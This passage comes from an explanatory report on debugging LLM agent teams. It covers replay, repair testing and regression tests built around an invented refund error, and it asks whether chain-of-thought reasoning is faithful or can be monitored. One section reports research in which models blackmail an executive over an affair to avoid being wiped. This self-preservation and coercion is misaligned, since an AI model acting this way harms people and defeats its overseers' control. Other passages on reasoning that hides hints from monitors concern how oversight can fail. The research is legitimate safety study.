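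The study also has no unedited re-runs, and some differences would arise by chance even though the researchers set the temperature to zero. The median deletion had no effect on any of the three measures, while the rest made the answers substantially better or worse. On average, the answers were slightly better after a deletion. This pattern would be expected if many of the changes were due to chance. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, removing any text changes the prompt and could lead the agent to act differently. A better control would replace the document with an unrelated one of the same length. If replacing plainly irrelevant documents made the run worse about as often as replacing other documents, a single bad result after a deletion would be no reason to call a document important.

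## Testing whether a repair works

When an edited branch of the refund run pays the right $48, the developer might make any of three claims:

- The run now succeeds. A single branch shows this.
- The edit made it succeed. To show this, the developer needs unedited re-runs for comparison.
- The fix will hold on other runs. An edited message changes only one run, so the developer has to turn it into something permanent, such as a standing instruction or a check in the refund tool, and test that on other complaints.

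Studies of automatic repair usually count how many failed runs succeed after the repair. Canale and Soulis reviewed earlier replay methods and found none that compared each repair with an unedited re-run from the same step.

### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

DoVer automates the edit and the re-run. Ma and colleagues built it by adapting AGDebugger to work without a person. It has four stages:

1. Trial segmentation. A model splits the log of a failed run into trials. A trial is one plan and the steps that carry it out, so a new trial starts whenever the team makes a new plan.
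2. Failure attribution. For each trial, the model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. Intervention generation. The model writes an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions.
4. Intervention execution. The software restores the state before the suspect step, applies the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

Ma and colleagues chose to test diagnoses this way after checking the labels in Who&When, the log-reading benchmark. They judged the labels uncertain for 14 of its 29 failures on GAIA tasks, some for more than one reason. In nine, the run contained several trials, each with its own possible mistake. In five, it was unclear which agent was to blame. For example, an orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma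 and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

They then tested DoVer on four sets of failures. Three came from Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator, and the fourth came from MathChat, a group of agents that solve school maths problems together.

| Failures | Trials edited | Re-runs that succeeded | Inconclusive trials |
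|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench web tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – |

In most inconclusive trials, the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one, DoVer's edit instructed the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no action for that and scrolled down one page instead. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it can't add abilities to other agents. Ma and colleagues added a scroll-to-bottom tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits solved three of the inconclusive cases. They didn't report whether the improved agents could also solve those cases without the edits.

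DoVer calls a diagnosis refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two of the three runs but made little progress. In one case, the model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, and the edit told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened that file, so the edit changed nothing and the diagnosis was wrong. But a correct diagnosis could also be refuted if the edit is badly written.

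The model that writes the edits also receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to reveal it. Knowing the answer could still help it choose a promising line of search, so DoVer would probably do worse than these figures on a research question nobody has answered yet. This hardly matters for a refund, because the shop can look up the right amount.

### When two successes in three are luck

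DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three edited runs succeed. If unedited re-runs from the same point would succeed with probability p, an edit that has no effect passes this test with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| Success rate without the edit | Chance that a useless edit passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% |

DoVer also tests several trials per failure, about four on average for the Who&When GAIA tasks. If four edits are useless and runs succeed 10% of the time anyway, the chance that at least one edit passes is about 11%. If runs succeed 40% of the time, that chance is 82%. The rule can also reject a real improvement, since an edit that raises the success rate from zero to 50% passes only half the time. The rule doesn't require the agents to have followed the edit, so two successes count as validation even if the agents ignored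 it.

On the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods but didn't run the unedited control. In one method, the model criticised its final answer and rewrote it. In the other, the team received the criticism as an extra message and got one more round. Neither method repaired any of the failures. But both started from the end of the run, whereas DoVer restarted from the middle and made about twelve runs per failure, so the comparison doesn't show how often the team would have succeeded if restarted from the same points without an edit.

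### The missing control

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) ran this control on other failures. They used a model to find errors that agents made during a run. For each error, they restored the state just before it and continued the run in two versions, one with the original step and one with a corrected step. The table shows how often failed runs then succeeded, out of 50 for each combination of team and task set.

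| Team and tasks | Unedited | Corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33 to 60) |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (29 to 54) |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (16 to 40) |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (8 to 38) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3 to 18) |
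| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−3 to 13) |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11 to 3) |

For GSMPlus, this casts doubt on DoVer's best result. DoVer's edited runs succeeded 49.0% of the time, but here 42.1% of failed runs succeeded with no edit. A high success rate without edits is expected because DoVer's maths team had solved about 91% of the 2,400 problems at the first attempt, so many of its failures may have been bad luck.

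The GAIA results are more favourable to DoVer. Unedited re-runs succeeded only 2.7% of the time, compared with DoVer's 17.6% and 27.5% on such tasks. With a 2.7% success rate, a useless edit would pass the two-in-three rule about 0.2% of the time. A few failed tasks may succeed much more often than this average when re-run unedited, but luck probably doesn't explain most of DoVer's validated diagnoses on GAIA.

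Both comparisons are rough because the two studies used different failures and partly different models. DoVer also looked for the decisive mistake in each trial, while Huang and colleagues corrected errors that hadn't decided the outcome on their own.

Unedited re-runs can succeed even when a failure seems persistent. Canale and Soulis used runs with recurring failures, which also rarely succeeded when restarted from the first irreversible action. When they restarted these runs from randomly chosen steps without editing them, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded.

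The control therefore has to start at the same step as the edit. In one of their runs, an agent in a simulated shop failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer about late-delivery refunds. Seven of the models that diagnosed this run rewrote the email at step 43 and succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, against 1 of 5 without the edit. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five runs succeeded, but 3 of 5 unedited re-runs from that step did. Without the control, this edit would have looked merely useless, when it may well have made the outcome worse. (Five runs on each side are too few to be sure.)

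### Full re-runs against targeted repair

A simpler way to repair a failed run is to restart the whole task. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested whether this fixes the original failure or just produces a luckier run. They gave 200 web tasks to teams built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the step where each failure began and what kind it was, and a fourth made the final decision. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases. The resulting dataset is called SymFail.

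SymTrace replays a run up to a chosen step, checking each request against the record, then lets the agents continue live. The same failure recurred in 68% of full re-runs and in 81% of replays that started at the failing step. Of the failures tested, 41% recurred in all three attempts with full re-runs and 52% did with replay.

Few full re-runs succeeded, so most of those that didn't repeat the original failure must have failed in a new way. A developer who tests a fix by restarting the task may therefore be testing it on a different mistake. Replay helped most when the failure came late. When replay could keep at least nine earlier steps fixed, the same failure recurred about 26 percentage points more often than with full re-runs. In 71% of cases, replay could keep only two or three steps fixed, and the gain was about 10 points. A model judged whether two failures were the same. In a check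 of 72 of its judgments, the confirmed mistakes were all recurrences it had missed, so the true rates are probably slightly higher.

Luan and colleagues also developed a targeted method called Suspicious-Node Intervention. After each step, fixed rules look for four symptoms:

- The agent breaks a constraint of the task.
- It repeats itself without making progress.
- It carries on despite an unresolved error.
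- Its plan, action and result don't match.

If a rule matches, a model confirms or rejects the symptom, and the software computes a suspicion score. SymTrace rebuilds the run up to the first step that scores high enough, then adds a message with the symptom's name, the quoted evidence and a request for the agent to revise the step.

| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
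| Restart the task | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart and reflect on the old answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with general criticism of the old answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay with general advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay with general advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Suspicious-Node Intervention | 1 | 20.15% |

Asking the team to reflect worked no better than simply restarting, and the small differences between the three kinds of restart could be due to chance. The targeted method repaired nearly three times as many failures as the best restart method, with one attempt instead of up to three, and it came first in all three frameworks.

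Luan and colleagues tested the choice of step and the repair advice together, so their experiment can't show which part of the method was responsible. In the random-step control, they changed both, using a random step and telling the agent only to re-check the task requirements and correct any issue. They didn't try the specific advice at a random step, the general advice at the suspicious step, or a replay from the suspicious step with no advice. For the refund, a developer could test a message such as "480 is an order number" by comparing it with general advice and with no advice at the same step.

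The method also ran only on failed runs, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt a run that was going well. And 70 of the 200 tasks required changing something on a website. Replay doesn't repeat such changes, so some teams may have continued on a site that lacked them.

### A correct answer without the evidence

A correct final answer isn't enough to show even that a run now succeeds. One of the SymFail tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages the agent team retrieved didn't contain the data. After two of the restart methods, the team replied that it couldn't determine the rate. After a plain restart, it answered 30%, and the benchmark marked this correct, although the team had said it was relying on general historical patterns.

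A refund can also be correct even though the Coordinator took the amount from the wrong source. If the customer's complaint mentions $48, the Coordinator might use that figure instead of the one in the order record. The test would pass, but a later customer who claimed $480 for a $48 order might receive $480. Before accepting a repair, the developer should trace the amount back and check that it came from the shop's database.

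### Whether the fix holds on other runs

A repaired run may not succeed a second time. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each three times with the same settings. Thirty-nine of the 54 failed at least once, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. The study counted a targeted repair as successful if it worked once, so the 20.15% figure estimates how often a single intervention works. The share of failures that can be repaired reliably is probably smaller.

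Other studies have found similar instability. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent settings finished in some repeated runs but not in others, with the share ranging from 18% to 72% by task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

They recommend reporting two figures for k attempts: the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all do (pass^k). If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are

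pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

In the invented refund experiment, 17 of the 20 edited branches paid the right amount, so the success rate p is about 0.85. For three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 99.7%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 61%. The lower figure matters more to a shop, because it pays each refund once and needs every one to be right. At this rate, it would get ten such refunds in a row right about 20% of the time.

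A repair can also damage runs that were already going well. Huang and colleagues corrected errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. For MetaGPT, 98.0% of the successful runs succeeded again when replayed unedited, compared with 91.7% after a correction. The other agent teams showed smaller changes in both directions. Developers need to re-run the successful runs unedited too, because otherwise they could easily blame a repair for a failure caused by ordinary variation. For Magentic-One, only 36.7% of successful runs succeeded again even without a correction.

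The test complaints should include refunds that the team already handles correctly and cases where the new rule could go wrong, such as an order with two separate charges, a partial refund, or an order whose number equals its price.

### Turning the incident into a regression test

Suppose the shop adds a check to the refund tool:

```python
def refund(complaint, amount):
    charge = lookup_charge(complaint)
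    if amount > charge:
        return "Refused: more than the customer paid"
    return pay(complaint, amount)
```

A developer may remove or break this check months later while changing something else. A regression test runs after every code change and confirms that an old fault hasn't returned. But running twenty live branches each time would be slow and expensive, and developers soon ignore a test that sometimes fails by chance.

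*Chronicle* describes a tool that builds such a test from the recorded incident. The developer marks each place where the software calls a model, calls a tool or decides which agent goes next. The tool records the original run at these places. In the test, the developer chooses which calls run live with the current code, and the rest return their recorded results. The creators call this cut-point replay. For the refund, the choice could be:

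| Call | In the test |
|---|---|
| Every model call up to the proposal refund(480) | From the record |
| `find_order` | From the record |
| `refund`, with the new check | Live, with a simulated payment service |
| Model calls after the refund | From the record |

The test then confirms that the tool rejected the $480 refund. It should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The recorded closing messages will still describe a successful refund, but this doesn't affect the test, which checks only the tool. The new `lookup_charge` call has no recorded result, so it also has to run live, on a copy of the database that contains the $48 charge.

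The refund tool has to run live during the test. If every call returned its recorded result (full stubbing), the test would show the $480 payment whether or not the check existed. Developers can also write fake model replies by hand, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes, but a recording lets the test use the call that caused the harm.

### How well these tests catch mistakes

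*Chronicle* reports tests on six small incidents. One nearly matches the refund example, with a refund based on an order number. In another, an agent read a dollar amount as a number of shares, and in a third, an agent deleted a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless rewording. Full stubbing gave the same verdict on all three versions.

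They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing > with ≥ or altering a number. Programmers call the altered versions mutants, and a good test should detect the harmful ones.

| What happened to the mutants | Number |
|---|---|
| The cut-point test caught them | 51 |
| They behaved identically on the recorded input | 110 |
| They changed only details that the test ignores, such as a status label | 31 |

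Full stubbing caught no mutants. The cut-point tests caught 51 (62%) of the 82 mutants that changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, including every one that let the unsafe action through.

The 110 that no test on these recordings could catch show the limit of testing a single incident. Suppose someone changes `amount > charge` to `amount >= charge` in the shop's refund tool. The tool still refuses $480, so the test passes, but it now also refuses every correct full refund. Adding a recording of an ordinary $48 refund would catch this.

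This is a small demonstration. The same people wrote the incidents, checks and tests, so the six correct verdicts were to be expected. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops or messages between agents. The models were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tool handles real model replies. The tool also can't yet record parallel tool calls, which many teams of agents use.

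The tool stops the test if a call served from the record happens more or fewer times than it did originally. For example, if the Coordinator's code later sends Records a second request, the test will stop and the developer will have to update the recording. The repaired team may no longer propose refund(480), so the developer should make sure the new recording still contains it. Without it, the test would no longer check for the original fault.

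### Repairs that need live model calls

Recorded model replies can't test a new instruction, because the model wrote them under the old one. If the repair tells Records to label every number, Records and the agents that read its report have to run live. With the *Chronicle* tool, it's easy to reuse an old reply without noticing, because the tool finds recorded results by the call's name and position and doesn't compare the prompts. It would return the old "480" in response to the new instruction, whereas SymTrace would stop at the changed prompt.

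*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, called mock replay. Tool results come from the record while a new model or prompt runs live, and a report compares the conclusions at each step with the original ones. The paper's example uses 50 saved investigations as a test set. Mock replay shows how a new model interprets the same facts, but if the new model looks up something the old one didn't, the record has no result to return.

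Because live results vary, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. In its example, an agent that sends support tickets to the right department falls from 93% to 71% accuracy after the provider updates the model without notice. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 44 tickets before the update and 44 after, by the sample-size formula used for the refund branches. A test that uses only recorded model replies would keep passing, because it never calls the new model. The shop can run the recorded refund test after every code change, but it also needs to run a batch of live test refunds regularly, even when it has changed nothing.

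## What an agent's written reasoning shows about its decisions

The repaired refund tool would block the $480 payment, but the developer still wouldn't know why Records sent a bare "480" in the first place. Many models write a chain of thought before they act, so that is a natural place to look. Suppose Records wrote these (invented) sentences just before step 4:

1. The lookup returned order number 480 and amount $48.
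2. The Coordinator asked for the order.
3. The order number identifies it, so I'll send that.

This may not be the real explanation, even though it reads like a complete one. With most commercial models, the developer wouldn't have these sentences.

### What developers can read in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own server gets every token it generates, including the reasoning. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, mentions that the company's open-weight gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. The large commercial providers return an encrypted copy of the reasoning and, at most, a readable summary.

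Anthropic's *Thinking* says that a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and that the newest Claude models leave them out unless the developer asks for them. No setting returns the original text, and Claude may refuse a prompt that asks it to put its internal reasoning in its answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. Google's *Thinking*, which covers Gemini 4, says developers can inspect the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, but the panel it describes shows summaries.

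| Model | Readable reasoning | What the developer sends back | Check on the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, on the developer's own server | All of it | Ordinary text, which they can edit | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary, on request | An encrypted block, unchanged | Error or lost reasoning if anything before the block has changed |
| GPT-6.2 | A summary, on request | An encrypted item | Lost reasoning if someone has edited or inserted content before it |
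| Gemini | A summary, on request | An encrypted signature, unchanged | Error if a tool call in the current turn lacks its signature |

The Gemini check comes from Google's *Thought signatures*.

A summary of Records' reasoning might read "Reporting the order number to the Coordinator". This is accurate but leaves out the third sentence, which is the one the developer needs. If a summary doesn't mention something, the developer can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser dropped it.

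Between tool calls, some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching. These updates aren't reasoning, but they look the same as reasoning when a developer turns summaries on, so the developer could mistake them for the model's reasons.

### Edits that remove hidden reasoning

Developers can't edit encrypted reasoning. If they write their own text into the empty field of a Claude thinking block, the API ignores it. On the newest models, changing an earlier part of the conversation can remove the reasoning that follows it.

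Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the check. When a developer sends reasoning back, the API compares the system prompt, tool descriptions and earlier messages with the ones the model had when it generated that reasoning. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the affected reasoning.

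Both companies say they want to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. Anthropic explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that comes before it.

For debugging, the safest place to edit is the end of the restored history, because no old reasoning comes after it. For example, Records reads the new request at step 2 before it has reasoned about anything. Changing a system prompt is riskier because it comes before everything else. Suppose the developer restores the checkpoint from just before step 5 and adds a rule about checking amounts to the Coordinator's system prompt. The Coordinator's reasoning from steps 1 and 2 no longer matches the prompt, so the API may drop it. If it does, the branch tests the effect of both the new rule and the missing reasoning.

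A fair control would add a harmless sentence to the other group's system prompt, so that both groups lose the same reasoning. The API's response lists the reasoning it dropped, so this is easy to verify. Switching models has a similar effect. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2, so a branch that switches from Fable to Opus starts without it.

Claude 4.6 and later models also reject prefilling, and the newest ones reject any temperature other than the default. Experiments that cut a chain of thought partway through and continue from there therefore need models that give developers more control, usually open-weight ones.

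### Explaining a decision and influencing it

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as the degree to which a model's stated reasoning causes its output. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that reasoning text can affect what a model does without straightforwardly explaining what happens inside it.

The third sentence in the refund example influences the decision if replacing it changes how often Records sends a bare number. It explains the decision if it gives the real reason. A sentence can do either without the other. Records may send bare numbers because its system prompt contains an example that does so, and not because of the reason it wrote about identifying the order. Having that sentence in the context could still make a bare number more likely. Or the stated reason could be the real one, but replacing the sentence might have no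 effect because Records would have acted on that reason without writing it down.

A third property is monitorability, which means that someone reading the reasoning can detect what they are looking for, such as a plan to deceive the user. Reasoning can leave out a great deal and still reveal such a plan. As its title says, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats these two properties as needing separate support.

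Re-sampling can directly measure how much an agent's written reasoning influences its decisions. It is less useful for showing whether that reasoning explains them, because two different internal processes could produce the same sentences and react the same way to changes.

### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the method on maths problems. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. For every sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from 100 that replaced it with a new one.

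To compare the two sets of answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

The importance of sentence Sᵢ is then

importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(answer | Sᵢ replaced) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)]

The model sometimes rewords the old sentence only slightly, which doesn't help measure that sentence's importance. The formula therefore counts only replacements with a clearly different meaning, based on similarity scores from a separate model.

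In the refund example, suppose that keeping Records' third sentence leads to a wrong refund 90% of the time and replacing it does so 40% of the time. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

An older way to measure a sentence's importance stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but with re-sampling, the most important sentences were those that set a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step. One problem shows why the two methods can disagree. The model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20. (The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary.) Once the model has chosen that approach, it will almost certainly do the multiplication. Re-sampling can therefore identify the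 choice of approach as the important step, while forcing an answer identifies the multiplication.

The method is expensive. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence come to about 14,400 per chain.

### Re-sampling a decision to blackmail

*Thought Branches* applied the method to an agent's decision. In the scenario, from an earlier Anthropic study, a model called Alex handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, plans to wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Johnson is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair.

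Macar and colleagues used four open-weight models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and re-sampled 100 times from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

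The original importance formula gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. The problem is that a model may bring a removed idea back. If the developer replaces "Must prevent wipe at all costs", the model can write much the same thing two sentences later, and the replacement then appears to have made no difference. To measure this, the researchers calculated a resilience score for each sentence:

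1. Re-sample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score and re-sample again from the new sentence.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

They then calculated a second version of importance, called importance++, using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

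Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003, a divergence that corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points when two outcomes are about equally likely. Planning sentences scored higher. Inserting statements about self-preservation also hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail.

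Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to rationalisations of the blackmail than to causes of it. They call the result suggestive rather than definitive because the method doesn't look inside the model.

The experiment gives good evidence that *stating* a wish to survive had little effect on these models, but much weaker evidence about whether they were acting to avoid the wipe. Removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the threat, because the emails about the wipe are still in the prompt. The aim of surviving can also remain in other sentences, such as the paper's example of a planning sentence in which the model plans to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe. The high score for planning is also partly a result of the design, since a continuation that never mentions a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail.

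### Inserted sentences and the model's own

Macar and colleagues also tested whether they could deter the models by adding sentences to the models' reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The experiment included a second scenario in which the model could report someone's misconduct.

Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning that the researchers wrote them by hand or copied them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. Inserting these had effects close to zero. For the on-policy version, the researchers re-sampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour completely.

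The table shows how the models reacted immediately after an insertion in the blackmail scenario.

| Source of the sentence | No reaction | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Re-sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored off-policy sentences, which they had not generated themselves, more than twice as often as their own. In one case, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model carried on discussing a keycard without responding to it. But the share of changed plans differs by only a few percentage points between the two kinds of sentence, so most of the difference in final outcomes must come from later in the reasoning.

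Some of the advantage of sentences the model writes itself might come from their more specific wording, not from authorship. A sentence written in context can refer to the plan the model is considering, whereas "But I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere. Either way, if a developer inserts a sentence by hand and sees no change, that doesn't show that the reasoning is irrelevant. The advantage also supports re-sampling an agent's own message until a suitable one appears, instead of writing a replacement.

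### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A model's reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

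They then cut each chain after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the chain 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. If a single sentence had carried the hint's influence, the share would have jumped when that sentence was added.

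Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint. A monitor that searches for one false statement could miss this bias because each step may look reasonable.

The result applies to questions on which the hint changed the answer, and the researchers chose chains that didn't mention the hint. The result therefore doesn't show how common unmentioned influences are. Macar and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer.

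In the refund run, a saved note about an earlier $480 refund could work the same way. It could make the Coordinator slightly less likely to ask what "480" means, even if the Coordinator's reasoning never mentions the note. Deleting the note and re-running would test this better than checking the reasoning for a mention of it.

Written reasoning can still be informative when the cause of a decision doesn't appear in it. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on a CV, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They re-sampled from each sentence to measure how different comments in the reasoning affected the decision. Describing a candidate as overqualified, for example, made the model more likely to reject them.

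Across eight CVs, comments that were more common for one group tended to have effects in the same direction as the difference in interview rates (r = 0.25). A separate statistical analysis attributed 77.5% of that difference to which comments appeared, and the result was significant for five of the eight CVs. This analysis didn't use re-sampling, so some of the 77.5% may come from sentences that only report a decision the model had already reached. Still, someone reading hundreds of these chains could learn that the model treats the groups differently, and how, even though this isn't stated in any single chain.

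### When contradicting the reasoning changes nothing

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o by reversing the first step of its reasoning. The agent then continued from the reversed step to a new answer. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how similar the new answer a* was to the original a, and the sensitivity was

φ = 1 − similarity(a, a*)

Khanzadeh counted a violation when the reversal was strong enough to expect a change but the answer stayed nearly the same.

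| Type of question | Average sensitivity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Maths | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step was a denial that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning in such cases is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from knowledge already stored in the model.

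These numbers should be read with caution. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 chains of thought. The rates in the table can't come from those 30 chains, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 cases and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, for a total of at least 35. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also well behind current models.

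The interpretation is also open to question. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. In those runs, the later reasoning may have worked as it should by correcting a false statement. A reversed step is also off-policy text, and edits of that kind had little effect in *Thought Branches*. The experiment shows that the agent's answers to factual questions didn't depend on one false sentence, but not that they would have stayed the same without any reasoning.

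Some of the change in the maths result could be ordinary variation between runs, and the reported results include no unedited re-runs to measure that variation.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a different gap, between agents' reasoning and the decisions they stated. Agents carried out those decisions, but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. Records' three sentences would fit this pattern. The first contains both numbers, but in the third Records chooses the order number, and it then acts on that choice. The paper also warns that how faithful a model appears depends on the method of measurement, so a model that scores low on one method may not score low on another.

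### How useful the text is as evidence

Reading an agent's reasoning is easiest to justify for difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a task needs more steps than that allows. Macar and colleagues cite this argument and expect the written reasoning to match the model's internal processing more often in complex scenarios. The *Ariadne* results are consistent with this, since the agent was much more sensitive to its written steps when doing maths than when recalling facts.

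Recent models may weaken this argument. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. OpenAI also said that the model can complete far more tasks without any chain of thought. The argument covers fewer tasks as models do more without written reasoning, and it probably never covered the choice between 480 and 48.

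How much a reader can learn from written reasoning also depends on the situation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes two examples. In a benchmark called MonitorBench, monitoring worked less well when a planted clue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the reasoning leading to it. In another evaluation, readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much summaries or full reasoning helped them depended substantially on whether they also saw the prompt and on how capable they were.

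People who consider the text misleading worry mainly that a fluent explanation can give a developer false confidence and persuade them to stop looking, as Records' three sentences might. People who consider it useful can agree and still point out that a stated plan to blackmail someone is valuable to find, even if the stated motive is wrong. On the evidence so far, both seem right about different uses. A specific statement in the reasoning is a good lead, which a developer can test by changing what the agent received. If the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no effect, because hints and names affected decisions without appearing in the text.

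In the refund example, the third sentence suggests that Records interpreted the Coordinator's request as asking only for an order number. The edited request at step 2 tests this, and the result is evidence whether or not Records' explanation accurately describes how it made its decision.

### Activations and other things outside the text

Even a complete chain of thought is only the model's output. An ordinary trace omits the activations, the many internal numbers the model computes to produce each token. These activations can affect what the model reports. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, replacing a stored representation changed whether Llama reported an insertion, although the text stayed the same.

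Agents may also exchange information in forms other than text. If developers connect two models so that one passes its activations directly to the other, a log of messages won't contain those activations. A Gemini thought step may also have no text summary when its content is an image, according to Google.

Some interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, can check conclusions drawn from the text. Bogdan and colleagues used two. First, they examined attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked a result. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random. Second, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens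 changed.

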